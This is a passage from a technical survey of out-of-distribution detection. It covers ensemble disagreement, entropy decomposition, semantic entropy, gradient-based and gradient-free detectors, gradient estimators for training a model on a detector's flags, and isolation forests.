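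If the gap between ID and OOD data is known to be τ, however, everything within τ of a training example must be ID. The learner can accept exactly those inputs, much as a nearest-neighbor detector with k = 1 does. If the ID region has a limited size, enough training examples will cover nearly all of the ID data, but the number needed can be impractical. A square with sides ten times τ contains a hundred cells of side τ, but a ten-dimensional cube with the same sides contains ten billion.

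The smoothness assumption offers some support for density-based detectors. If the ID density can't jump, it must be low near the edge of the ID region, so few ID inputs lie there. A learner can estimate the density and accept only inputs from regions where it is clearly high. This works with any outliers that don't overlap with the ID data, but it requires an accurate density estimate, which is hard to obtain for high-dimensional data such as images.

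If the ID region is convex, the learner can accept everything inside the smallest convex shape that contains the training examples. This fails if most of the ID data lie exactly on a curved edge, such as a circle. For finitely many training examples on a circle, that shape is a polygon, which misses almost all of the circle. Requiring the ID distribution to have a density rules this out, because the edge then has zero probability.

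Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks have favorable properties of this kind. But ID data alone can't confirm the most important assumption, that outliers will stay outside the ID region or at least τ away from it. Justifying that assumption requires knowledge of the inputs the system is likely to encounter.

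## Detectors that compare several models

A disagreement-based detector runs an input through several models and flags it if their answers differ. Training pushes the models to agree on the training data, but their answers can still differ on other inputs. Suppose every cat in the training data is small with pointed ears, and every dog is large with floppy ears. One model may learn to rely on size and another on ears. Both classify the training data perfectly, but they disagree about a wolf, which is large and has pointed ears.

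### Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout

A deep ensemble is a group of separately trained networks with the same architecture. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) recommended using five networks. Each network starts from different random parameters and is trained to minimize an ordinary classification loss, with the training examples in a different random order. At test time, the ensemble's prediction is the average of the networks' probabilities.

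Bagging, an older way to make ensemble members differ, trains each on a random sample drawn with replacement from the training data. On average, such a sample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their ensembles worse, probably because deep networks benefit from more data.

Monte Carlo dropout gets several predictions from a single network. Dropout sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training and is normally switched off afterwards. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, leave it on, run the same input through the network many times, and use the average as the prediction and the spread as a measure of uncertainty. In one example, they trained a network on atmospheric carbon dioxide readings and tested it far outside the period covered. With dropout off, the network gave a nonsensical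 value with no sign of uncertainty. Leaving dropout on didn't correct the value, but it produced a wide spread of predictions.

Gal and Ghahramani proved that training with dropout approximates Bayesian inference, which keeps a probability distribution over all parameter settings instead of choosing one. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues doubted that this interpretation holds when engineers fix the dropout rate in advance, because a sensible Bayesian distribution has to depend on the data. They found it more plausible to interpret dropout as an ensemble of models that share parameters.

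### Splitting the entropy

The entropy of a prediction measures how evenly its probability is spread over the classes:

H(p) = −Σ p(k) log p(k)

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For an ensemble of M members with predictions p₁ to p_M and average prediction p̄, the entropy of the average has two parts:

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(p_m) + I

The first part is the members' average entropy, which estimates aleatoric uncertainty, or randomness in the data that more training examples can't remove. The second part, I, is the mutual information between the predicted class and the choice of member. It measures disagreement between members and estimates epistemic uncertainty, or limited knowledge that more data could reduce. The table gives three examples with two members and two classes.

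| Predictions of the two members | Total entropy | Average entropy | Disagreement (I) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.99, 0.01) and (0.99, 0.01) | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

The average prediction is (0.5, 0.5) in the first two cases, so any score based on the average alone, such as its MSP, is the same for both. Disagreement between the members distinguishes the two cases, which matters because the second could be an ambiguous ID photograph that a good detector should accept. In the third case, both members are confident and agree, so if the input is OOD, neither total entropy nor disagreement will reveal it.

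Another measure of disagreement counts only differences in the most likely class, so it gives zero for members that predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4), while their mutual information is 0.063. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, compared several such measures and found that mutual information worked best for OOD detection.

### Why members agree on unfamiliar inputs

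Measuring disagreement between models doesn't explicitly compare an input with the training inputs, as *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) points out. It reveals an unfamiliar input only if the models respond to it differently. For example, if every model relies on ears to recognize cats, they will all confidently classify the wolf as a cat.

This can easily happen, because the members share their training data, architecture and loss. Kirsch describes an extreme case in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024). In theory, infinitely wide networks trained under certain conditions all converge to the same function, whatever their starting parameters, so they never disagree. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found a similar problem in ensembles of finite networks for graph-structured data, whose members kept agreeing under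 covariate shift even as their errors grew.

Ensemble members that share layers can differ even less. In *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024) built a five-member ensemble on one frozen network, training only the last two layers of each member. The five members gave an average of 1.05 distinct answers per ordinary ImageNet image and 1.23 per outlier from OpenImages. In detecting those outliers, a disagreement score had an AUROC of only 58.9%, while the MSP of the average prediction reached 91.1%. A single model reached 90.9%, so the ensemble added only 0.2 percentage points.

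### Training members to disagree

The simplest way to make the models differ more is to vary their training settings. When Rubinstein and colleagues did this, the AUROC of the disagreement score on OpenImages rose from 58.9% to 88.9%. Other methods add a training penalty for similarity between the models.

Penalizing ensemble members for having similar parameters may not make their predictions differ, because networks with very different parameters can compute nearly the same function. In *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (2026), such a penalty raised a measure of the difference between members' weights from 0.04 to 0.98, out of a maximum of 1, but their predictions still varied far less than those of separately trained networks. Penalizing similar predictions instead gave significantly better far-OOD detection, with no loss of accuracy.

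Ensemble members should disagree about outliers but not about ID inputs. *Improving robustness and calibration in ensembles with diversity regularization* (2022) found that encouraging diversity on OOD data improved detection, but encouraging it on ID data worsened detection. Suitable inputs for the members to disagree about are hard to find. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) uses blurred training images instead of real outliers.

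Rubinstein and colleagues use difficult training images. For a pair of members, their penalty is:

−log(p(1 − q) + q(1 − p))

Here p and q are the probabilities that the two members give to the first member's predicted class. The penalty is 1.71 when p and q are both 0.9, but 0.20 when one is 0.9 and the other is 0.1, so training favors disagreement. The method gives more weight to images that the ensemble classifies poorly.

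This raised the AUROC of the disagreement score on OpenImages to 94.1%, but accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images fell from 85.5% to 82.9%. The version that best detected corrupted images had an accuracy of 1%, so it would be useful only alongside a separate classifier. Rubinstein and colleagues reported the versions that did best on the test outliers, which probably makes the gains look larger than they would be in practice.

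Another approach uses unlabeled inputs collected after deployment. In *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement*, Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang (2020) imagine a hospital that collects a week's X-rays, some of which may show a new disease. They fine-tune several copies of a trained classifier on the original training data plus the new batch, assigning the whole batch a different arbitrary label for each copy. The first copy might be trained with every new X-ray labeled "pneumonia", and the second with every new X-ray labeled "healthy".

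The copies learn the false labels more slowly for ID images than for OOD images, because the false labels for ID images conflict more with what the copies have already learned about familiar diseases. Stopping the training early therefore leaves copies that agree on most ID images and disagree on most OOD ones.

Țifrea and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, with five classes as ID data and the other five as outliers. The method achieved an AUROC of 89%, compared with 80% for an ordinary ensemble. On a similar split of CIFAR-100, it achieved 81%, compared with 78%. However, half of each unlabeled batch in these tests was OOD. The method also can't prepare a detector for the first example of a new class.

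### Epistemic uncertainty shrinks as data grow

Li and colleagues object that even a perfect measure of epistemic uncertainty would not solve OOD detection. Epistemic uncertainty is doubt about which model is right, and it shrinks as ID data accumulate. With unlimited pictures of cats and dogs, a Bayesian learner could become certain of the best way to tell them apart. Its epistemic uncertainty would then be close to zero for every input, including OOD inputs such as pictures of airplanes.

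To illustrate this, Li and colleagues took features from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet and fitted a linear layer to classify airplanes, dogs and trucks. They used a Laplace approximation, which finds the best parameters and places a Gaussian distribution around them to represent the remaining uncertainty. As they added training data, the Gaussian narrowed and OOD detection worsened, approaching the performance of a single model with fixed parameters. They conclude that these methods need particular caution when ID data are plentiful.

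The experiment's setup favors their conclusion because the features were fixed and only one linear layer was uncertain. Enough varied data will usually determine such a layer almost completely. A full network also learns its features. If all the cats in the training data are small with pointed ears and all the dogs are large with floppy ears, more such data won't show whether to classify by size or by ears. Networks that use different features can therefore still disagree about a wolf, which is large with pointed ears. But training may lead all the networks to use the same feature, so detection isn't guaranteed.

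Lower disagreement also doesn't have to make detection worse. If disagreement falls from 0.02 to 0.002 on ID inputs and from 0.2 to 0.02 on outliers, the ranking stays the same, and so does AUROC. Kirsch found that as networks trained on handwritten digits got wider, their disagreement fell, and so did the gap between the digits and images of clothing, but AUROC improved slightly.

In another experiment, Kirsch divided 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups and measured disagreement between the groups' average predictions. As the groups grew, disagreement on SVHN's house numbers dropped sharply and AUROC fell slowly. Shrinking disagreement can therefore harm detection, but it doesn't always. Both experiments varied the models rather than the amount of data, so they don't directly test Li and colleagues' claim.

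Disagreement between ensemble members doesn't always fall as training data grow. *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* (2024) trained ensembles of ten ResNet-18 networks on subsets of CIFAR-10. Disagreement on in-distribution images rose with more data up to about a thousand training images, then fell. Low disagreement can therefore also mean that the members have learned very little.

*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) found that disagreement between language models falls slowly as the models grow, while the part of their reducible error that disagreement doesn't reveal falls faster. Disagreement therefore captures a growing share of the reducible error. This is encouraging for ensembles of large models, but the finding concerns prediction error, not OOD detection.

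### How much ensembles help

In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) compared 23 uncertainty methods on ImageNet and a similar number on CIFAR-10. The table gives near-OOD AUROC, then far-OOD AUROC, for six of these methods, averaged over three runs.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 87.2% / 91.2% | 77.7% / 77.9% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 83.8% / 89.4% | 77.3% / 78.0% |
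| Laplace approximation | 86.8% / 90.1% | 78.5% / 82.1% |
| Deep ensemble | 90.1% / 92.8% | 78.3% / 82.0% |
| Credal wrapper | 91.8% / 95.2% | 80.0% / 82.8% |
| Ensemble with shared layers | 50.2% / 49.8% | 68.1% / 73.3% |

The deep ensemble beat the single network in all four tests, by 0.6 to 4.1 percentage points. Monte Carlo dropout gave no clear benefit on ImageNet and did worse than the single network on CIFAR-10. The ensemble with shared layers was no better than chance on CIFAR-10.

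These results weaken Li and colleagues' objection in practice. The deep ensemble and the Laplace approximation both still improved far-OOD detection by about four points on ImageNet, which has more than a million training images. However, a test at one dataset size can't show whether the benefit would shrink with more data.

The gains are still modest given that these detectors need several times the computation of a single network. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, describes deep ensembles as the de facto gold standard for measuring uncertainty but notes that their advantage narrows when each member's probabilities are well calibrated. In the *probly* tests, a single network with temperature scaling reached 78.8% on near-OOD ImageNet inputs, slightly above the deep ensemble. In the OpenOOD tests, activation shaping improved far-OOD detection on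 ImageNet by about ten points with only one network, though *probly* and OpenOOD trained their networks differently.

The credal wrapper did better than the standard deep ensemble in every test. It uses the same kind of ensemble but replaces the average prediction with a range for each class, from the lowest to the highest probability that any member gives. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) notes that the uncertainty still comes only from the members' different random starts. If all the members make the same confident mistake, the range is narrow.

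Disagreement can also help outside image classification. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) tested a five-member ensemble on hospital records, with adult intensive-care patients as ID data and newborns as outliers. Mutual information had an AUROC of 75.2%, compared with 70.1% for MSP. The test used only one trained ensemble, so it doesn't show how much the result would vary between training runs.

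### Trees and models behind an interface

Computing disagreement requires only the members' predictions. It needs no gradients and no access to features, and the members don't have to be neural networks. In a random forest, for example, each decision tree can give the proportion of each class among the training examples that reached the same leaf. The entropy formula then applies without any change. (Isolation forests also combine many trees, but they don't measure disagreement.)

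Hofman, Damke and colleagues applied the formula to an adaptive random forest, which keeps learning from a stream of data. When the inputs suddenly moved to a new region, disagreement rose briefly, then fell as the forest learned from the new examples. The average entropy stayed high because the labels in the new region were noisier. A detector based only on total entropy would have kept raising alarms after the forest had adapted.

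The same calculation works for models that run on someone else's server, as long as they return probabilities. If they return only labels, the detector can count votes. If three of five models answer "cat" and two answer "dog", the entropy of the vote shares (0.6, 0.4) is 0.673 nats. All of it counts as disagreement because each vote has zero entropy.

Votes don't show how close each model's prediction was to a tie. Two models that predict (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51) almost agree, and the mutual information computed from their probabilities is only 0.0002. Because their votes differ, the mutual information computed from the votes is 0.693, the maximum. Monte Carlo dropout usually can't be used through an interface that returns only predictions, because it requires switching off parts of the network.

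### Comparing sampled answers from a language model

Semantic entropy measures how much a language model's answers differ in meaning. Comparing their exact text would exaggerate disagreement, because the model can word the same answer in many ways. The detector randomly samples several answers to the same question. A second model, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then groups answers that mean the same thing. The score is the entropy of the group sizes.

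Suppose ten answers to "What is the capital of Australia?" all have different wording, but seven mean Canberra and three mean Sydney. Treating every wording as a separate answer gives an entropy of 2.303 nats. Grouping the answers by meaning gives a semantic entropy of 0.611 nats, which would be zero if all ten meant Canberra.

A related score, spectral entropy, represents each answer as a vector and measures how varied the vectors are. This lets it treat two answers as partly similar instead of sorting answers into strict groups. Both scores are included in *probly*. Neither needs gradients or access to the language model's parameters, but both require generating several answers per question and comparing them.

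The samples come from one model, so semantic entropy measures total uncertainty, not disagreement between models. A question such as "When did the war end?" can produce varied answers because it doesn't specify the war. Input clarification separates this ambiguity from missing knowledge by generating several more specific versions of the question and asking the model each one. Differences between the versions' answers point to ambiguity, while variation among answers to the same version points to missing knowledge.

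If a language model consistently gives the same wrong answer to an unfamiliar question, semantic entropy is zero and fails to flag the question, just as an ensemble fails when its members all agree. A high score alone doesn't show that a question is OOD, because familiar questions can also have many reasonable answers. Hofman, Damke and colleagues demonstrate the method on language models but don't test it as an OOD detector.

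## Where detectors use gradients, and what can replace them

A detection system can use gradients in three places. They can be used to compute an input's score or, earlier, to fit the detector. Training the main model may also require them if its objective includes the detector's output.

### ODIN

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, proposed ODIN, which makes two changes to the maximum softmax probability (MSP) detector. ODIN divides the logits by a temperature T before the softmax. It also shifts each pixel value slightly in the direction that makes the network more confident:

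new x = x + ε · sign(∇ log S(x))

Here S(x) is the MSP at temperature T, ∇ log S(x) lists the slope of its logarithm with respect to each pixel value, and ε is the size of the shift. The sign function keeps only whether each slope is positive, negative or zero. ODIN then runs the network on the new image and flags the original if the new MSP is low. In total, ODIN needs two forward passes and one backward pass per image.

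The shift helps if it raises the MSP of ID images more than that of OOD images. For a small ε, log S rises by about ε times the sum of the absolute slopes. With ε = 0.0012, log S rises by about 0.0024 if the sum is 2 and by about 0.0006 if it is 0.5. The difference is tiny, but the scores themselves also differ by tiny amounts at the temperature of 1,000 that Liang and colleagues used in their main example.

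At such a high temperature, the softmax is almost linear in the logits:

S ≈ 1/K + (highest logit − mean logit)/(K · T)

K is the number of classes. Without the shift, which is the only part of ODIN that needs a gradient, ODIN therefore ranks inputs almost exactly as LogitGap does, by how far the top logit exceeds the others.

In the original tests on CIFAR-10, ODIN reduced FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3% with cropped Tiny ImageNet images as the outliers. Liang and colleagues chose T and ε using 1,000 held-out images from each outlier dataset, although they found that it mattered little which outliers they used for tuning. Several of their test sets contained the resized images that OpenOOD later excluded. Under the OpenOOD protocol, ODIN did worse than plain MSP on CIFAR-10.

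### GradNorm

GradNorm measures the size of a gradient instead of using it to change the input. Huang, Geng and Li, in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, ask how strongly the network's parameters would have to change to make its prediction uniform. They take the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, between a uniform distribution u and the network's prediction p. The score is the sum of the absolute slopes of this divergence with respect to the final layer's weights W:

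S(x) = Σ |∂KL(u ‖ p)/∂W|

A low value is suspicious. The slope for the weight that connects feature i to class k is h(i) · (p(k) − 1/K), where h(i) is the value of the feature. The sum therefore splits into two factors:

S(x) = Σ |h(i)| · Σ |p(k) − 1/K|

GradNorm multiplies the total size of the features by a measure of how far the prediction is from uniform. If the features add up to 10 and the probabilities are 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, the distance from uniform is 1.13 and the score is 10 × 1.13 = 11.3. An ordinary forward pass supplies both factors, so GradNorm needs no backpropagation.

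Versions that do need it performed worse. On ImageNet, Huang and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 86.3% with the final layer alone and 81.1% with all the parameters. Each factor alone also scored lower than the combination, with 74.7% for the first and 81.7% for the second.

*How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?* (Igoe, Chung et al., 2022) concludes that GradNorm works because it combines features with predictions, not because it uses gradients. Replacing the prediction factor with the negative energy raised the average ImageNet AUROC from 86.4% to 87.9%. On six pairings of MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, the prediction factor alone reached 93.5%, compared with 90.6% for GradNorm.

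They also tested the popular explanation that a gradient shows how much a network would have to change its features to learn an unfamiliar input. If so, the gradients of all the layers should be more informative than those of the final layer alone. They designed a score whose objective also included correctly labeled training examples, so that fitting it would require real learning. AUROC was 92.5% with the final layer alone and 78.7% with all the layers.

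This criticism applies mainly to the size of the gradient. Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *Low-Dimensional Gradient Helps Out-of-Distribution Detection* that its direction is also informative. They reduce the gradient to its principal components, pass these to existing detectors, and report better detection on a wide range of tasks. *GradPCA* (2025) keeps the computation manageable by using the average gradient of each class. For the final layer, the direction can also be computed from the features and probabilities, so backpropagation is needed only for earlier layers.

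### GROOD

GROOD uses the gradient with respect to an artificial reference point. ElAraby, Sahoo and colleagues (2023), in *GROOD*, represent each class by the average of its training features and add one OOD prototype, a point q that stands for outliers. They turn the negative distances from an input's features h to all these points into probabilities with a softmax. The gradient of the classification loss for a known class, with respect to q, is then:

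g(h) = p(q) · (h − q)/‖h − q‖

The gradient's length is p(q), the probability assigned to the OOD prototype, and it points from the prototype to the input. The OOD score is the distance from g(h) to the nearest gradient of a training input.

Suppose the features lie on a line, with one class centered at 0 and the OOD prototype at 4. An input at 1 has a gradient of −0.12, and an input at 3 has a gradient of −0.88. If the training inputs lie between −1 and 1, their gradients lie between −0.02 and −0.12, so the input at 3 gets a score of about 0.76. The formula again makes backpropagation unnecessary.

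ElAraby and colleagues build the prototype without real outliers. They mix a training image's features at an early layer with the average features of its second most likely class, then run the mixture through the next layers. The prototype is the average of many such mixtures. Its position strongly affects detection. When they built it from 100 actual test outliers instead, near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K rose from 78.9% to 91.0%.

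The GROOD paper argues that the gradient is necessary because the plain distance to an OOD prototype reached only 79.9% on near-OOD inputs for CIFAR-10, compared with 91.2% for GROOD. But the plain distance also omits GROOD's search for the nearest training input. The ordinary k-nearest-neighbor (KNN) score, which keeps the search but uses no gradient, reached 90.6%. GROOD's advantage over KNN is much larger on ImageNet-1K, where the search alone can't explain it.

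### Local flatness

FOLD, a method from June 2026, uses curvature, which is how fast a slope changes. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* found that the loss has higher curvature for OOD inputs. On CIFAR-10, the largest curvature in any direction of the parameter space was about 6 times as high for near-OOD inputs as for ID inputs, and 17 times as high for far-OOD inputs. Measuring this required second derivatives across the whole network, which would be slow to compute in deployment.

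FOLD instead measures the curvature of the negative energy, log Σ exp(z(k)), with respect to the features. The final layer is linear, so the total curvature has a simple formula:

S(x) = Σ p(k)‖w(k)‖² − ‖Σ p(k)w(k)‖²

Here w(k) is the vector of final-layer weights for class k. The score is high when the network divides its probability among classes with very different weights. If two classes each have a probability of 0.5, the score is 1 for the weights (1, 0) and (−1, 0) but only 0.1 for (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). Doubt between two similar breeds of dog may therefore score lower than doubt between a dog and a truck, whereas MSP gives both cases the same score if the class probabilities are the same.

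FOLD needs no backward pass, and its measured running time was close to a forward pass's. Before computing the probabilities, it divides each feature vector by its length raised to a power α. Otherwise, very long feature vectors would make the softmax so confident that the curvature disappears.

Averaged over the four OpenOOD benchmarks, FOLD reached an AUROC of 87.2%, compared with 86.2% for KNN and 84.4% for MSP. Combining FOLD with ReAct raised its AUROC to 87.9%. Both FOLD results used validation outliers to choose α. A version that needs no outlier data hides the logit of the correct class in ID examples, treats these modified examples as outliers, and picks the α that best separates them from the unmodified ones. It reached 86.2%, the same as KNN, whose settings were also chosen using validation outliers.

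### Comparison with gradient-free scores

The table gives AUROC under the OpenOOD protocol, first for near-OOD and then for far-OOD inputs. ElAraby and colleagues measured GROOD, and the other figures come from Zhang and colleagues.

| Detector | Backward pass for each input? | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | No | 88.0% / 90.7% | 76.0% / 85.2% |
| MSP with temperature scaling | No | 88.1% / 91.0% | 77.1% / 87.6% |
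| Energy | No | 87.6% / 91.2% | 75.9% / 89.5% |
| KNN | No | 90.6% / 93.0% | 71.1% / 90.2% |
| ODIN | Yes | 82.9% / 88.0% | 74.8% / 89.5% |
| GradNorm | No, with the formula | 54.9% / 57.6% | 73.0% / 90.3% |
| GROOD | No, with the formula | 91.2% / 93.8% | 78.9% / 94.8% |

ODIN is the only detector in the table that needs a backward pass, and energy matched or beat it on all four tests. Pasarkar and Dieng list two newer detectors, IODIN and ADASCALE, that also use gradients to change the input and need the same extra computation.

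GradNorm was close to chance on CIFAR-10 but competitive on far-OOD inputs for ImageNet-1K. Its formula suggests why its performance varies so much. The first factor makes outliers look ID if they produce larger features than ID inputs do, and whether they do depends on the network. On a different CIFAR-10 network, Igoe and colleagues measured an AUROC of 99.5% for GradNorm against SVHN. On a vision transformer trained on ImageNet-1K, ElAraby and colleagues measured only 41.8% on far-OOD inputs, compared with 90.8% for GROOD.

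### Fitting a detector without gradients

Many detectors need no gradient descent beyond what trained the original network.

| Detector | What the engineer fits | Method |
|---|---|---|
| MSP, maximum logit, energy, GradNorm | Threshold | Sorting scores |
| ReAct | Limit on activations | Sorting activations |
| KNN | Collection of training features | Storing and scaling vectors |
| Mahalanobis, relative Mahalanobis | Means and covariances | Averaging and inverting matrices |
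| ViM | Main directions of the features | Finding eigenvectors |
| GROOD | Prototypes and training gradients | Averaging and applying the formula |
| Disagreement in a random forest | Splits in each tree | Counting classes on each side |
| Disagreement in a neural ensemble | Several networks | Gradient descent |
| Flows and diffusion models | Generative network | Gradient descent |
| Outlier exposure | Classifier | Gradient descent |

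Isolation forests and box monitors, which record the range of each feature, also need no gradients.

Some detectors have one or two extra settings, which an engineer can choose by trying many values. AUROC is a poor target for gradient descent because it counts correctly ordered pairs and stays flat until two scores change places. For ODIN, Liang and colleagues tried 10 temperatures and 21 shift sizes, or 210 combinations. Trying every combination quickly becomes impractical with more settings. Ten values for each of six settings would make a million combinations, and a generative network has far more than six parameters.

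### Training a model on a detector's verdict

An engineer may also want the main model to learn from a detector's flags. For example, a robot could learn to reach its goal while avoiding situations that a detector flags as unfamiliar. Suppose a single parameter θ controls how unusual the robot's behavior is, and the detector raises a flag F when θ exceeds a threshold t:

F(θ) = 1 if θ > t, and 0 otherwise

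F has a slope of zero on either side of its threshold, like a decision tree's if-then test, so the flag has no effect on the update, however heavily the training objective penalizes it.

One remedy is a smooth surrogate, the kind of S-shaped curve that soft decision trees use:

F̃(θ) = s((θ − t)/a), where s(v) = 1/(1 + e^(−v))

The slope is s(1 − s)/a, where a sets the width of the curve. It equals 0.25/a at the threshold t. With a = 0.1, the slope is 2.5 at the threshold but only 0.0005 at a distance of 1, so a narrow curve gives little guidance far from t. A wider curve gives more guidance there but resembles the real flag less.

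A surrogate requires one forward and one backward pass and adds no randomness, but it is biased because the model optimizes something other than the flag. In outlier exposure, training can reduce the loss without changing any flags, for example by making the model even less certain about an outlier that the detector already catches.

The straight-through estimator, familiar from decision trees, combines the real flag with the surrogate's slope:

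forward: F(θ); backward: ∂F/∂θ ≈ s(1 − s)/a

Suppose the input is a known outlier. The detector should flag it, so the loss is (1 − F)². With t = 2, a = 1 and θ = 1.5, the slope is −0.29 with the smooth surrogate and −0.47 with the straight-through estimator, so both raise θ. At θ = 2.5, the flag is correct and the straight-through slope is zero, but the surrogate's slope is −0.18, so it continues to increase θ.

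The straight-through estimator takes as much computation as a surrogate and adds no randomness either. But it is also biased, because the real slope is zero and the estimate generally isn't the exact gradient of the smooth loss. Following it isn't guaranteed to reduce the number of wrong flags.

### Estimating a slope from flags alone

Both of these substitutes require the engineer to know the score and the threshold. If the detector returns only a flag, the engineer can add random noise to θ and observe how often the flag appears. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the probability of a flag is:

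P(flag) = Φ((θ − t)/σ)

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function. This probability changes smoothly with θ, and its slope at θ = t is 0.399/σ, or 0.80 if σ = 0.5.

Adding noise also introduces bias. Suppose θ can range from 0 to 5, and the robot earns a reward of θ but loses 5 if the detector flags it. With a threshold of t = 2 and no noise, the best choice is θ = 2, the highest value that avoids a flag. With noise of σ = 0.5, the average reward is highest at θ = 1.17, because the robot must leave a margin. Reducing σ to 0.1 moves the best value to 1.76, but it also narrows the range around the threshold where the slope isn't close to zero.

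Finite differences estimate the slope by testing θ on both sides. With many parameters, θ is a vector and the estimate uses a random direction u, drawn from a standard Gaussian:

estimate = u · (F(θ + σu) − F(θ − σu))/(2σ)

Each estimate takes two calls to the system. DUO measures the sensitivity of a network's features in a similar way.

The score-function estimator, often called REINFORCE in reinforcement learning, needs only one call:

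estimate = (F(θ + σu) − b) · u/σ

In this name, "score" means the slope of a log probability, not an OOD score. The constant b, called a baseline, doesn't change the average estimate, because u averages zero, but a good choice of b reduces the variance.

On average, both estimators give the exact slope of the flag probability. The table shows how much they vary for a single parameter at θ = t. Its last column gives the number of calls needed to reduce the standard error to 10% of the slope.

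| Estimator | Average | Standard deviation of one estimate | Calls for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score function, b = 0 | 0.399/σ | 0.584/σ | About 214 |
| Score function, b = 0.5 | 0.399/σ | 0.301/σ | About 57 |
| Finite differences | 0.399/σ | 0.301/σ | About 114 |

With b = 0.5, the score-function estimate equals |u|/(2σ), the same as the finite difference, but needs half as many calls. The two match only when θ is at the threshold t. Farther away, flags become rare and the estimates less reliable. If θ is 2σ below t, the noise triggers a flag only 2.3% of the time, and the score-function estimator with b = 0 needs about 4,400 calls for the same relative error.

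The number of calls needed also grows with the number of parameters. For a smooth function of d parameters, a finite-difference estimate from one random direction has an expected squared error of about d + 1 times the squared length of the gradient. With a million parameters, it would take about a million random directions, or two million calls, to make the typical error as small as the gradient itself. Backpropagation computes all million slopes in a single backward pass.

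ODIN has the same problem if the classifier runs on someone else's server. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so estimating the gradient by shifting each value in both directions would take 6,144 calls per image. The server would also have to return probabilities, because a small shift rarely changes the predicted label.

A system can avoid much of this cost if only the detector lacks gradients. Suppose the detector reads 512 features from a network with millions of parameters. The engineer can estimate the detector's slopes with respect to the 512 features, then use ordinary backpropagation to carry them through the network:

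∂F/∂θ ≈ Σ (estimated ∂F/∂h(i)) · ∂h(i)/∂θ

Reinforcement learning uses a related shortcut when the model already makes random choices, such as a robot's next move. No extra noise is necessary, because the choices supply the randomness:

estimate = (F − b) · ∂ log p(choice)/∂θ

This estimate needs the gradient of the model's own log probability but nothing from inside the detector, so a model can learn to avoid flags even from a detector that returns only yes or no. The model learns slowly if flags are rare. Suppose a robot chooses between two moves, and the detector flags only the first, which the robot chooses 1% of the time. With b = 0, about 99 of every 100 trials give an estimate of zero.

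## Detectors built from trees, boxes and logical rules

Trees, boxes and logical rules divide inputs with yes-or-no tests, which have no useful gradient. Engineers can instead build most of these detectors by counting, sorting and making random choices.

### Isolation forests

An isolation forest flags inputs that random cuts quickly separate from the rest of the data. Fei Tony Liu, Kai Ming Ting and Zhi-Hua Zhou introduced it in 2008 for data without labels. The algorithm builds each tree from a random sample of the training data, often 256 points:

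1. Pick a feature at random.
2. Pick a split value at random between that feature's lowest and highest values in the sample.
3. Send points at or below the split value to the left and the others to the right.
4. Repeat on each side until every point stands alone.

The depth h(x) is the number of splits that x passes before it reaches the end of a branch. Suppose there is one feature, with values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. The gap between 4 and 10 takes up six of the nine units between the lowest and highest values, so the first split isolates the 10 in two-thirds of the trees. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Investigation on Inductive Bias of Isolation Forest*, derived a formula for the average depth of a training point when there is only one feature:

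average depth of x = Σ (length of gap)/(distance from x to the far end of the gap)

The sum includes every gap between neighboring points. The average depth for the point at 10 is 1/9 + 1/8 + 1/7 + 6/6 ≈ 1.4, compared with about 3.4 for the point at 3.

The OOD score compares the average depth with a typical depth for the sample size n:

s(x) = 2^(−E[h(x)]/c(n)), with c(n) = 2H(n − 1) − 2(n − 1)/n

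Here E[h(x)] is the average depth over the trees, and H(m) is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m. Inputs with higher scores are more suspicious. With n = 256, c is about 10.2, so an input with an average depth of 4 scores about 0.76, and one with an average depth of 10.2 scores 0.5.

The score stops rising outside the range of the training data. If the training values are 1, 2, 3 and 4, every split lies between 1 and 4, so new inputs of 5 and 5,000 follow the same path as the 4 and get the same score. An input that is extreme in several features at once usually scores higher, because few training points lie in that corner of the data.

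Zheng and colleagues also compared isolation forests with nearest-neighbor detectors, again for one feature. An isolation forest is less sensitive to an outlier between two groups of ordinary points. The distance the outlier needs from both groups to stand out grows with the square root of the number of ordinary points. Suppose the ordinary points are 0 to 4 and 10 to 14, one unit apart, and the outlier is 7. By the formula above, the outlier has an average depth of 3.5, while the ordinary points 0 and 14 have 3.1, so they look more suspicious. A nearest-neighbor detector with k = 1 ranks the outlier first, because it is three units from its nearest neighbor and every other point is one unit from its own.

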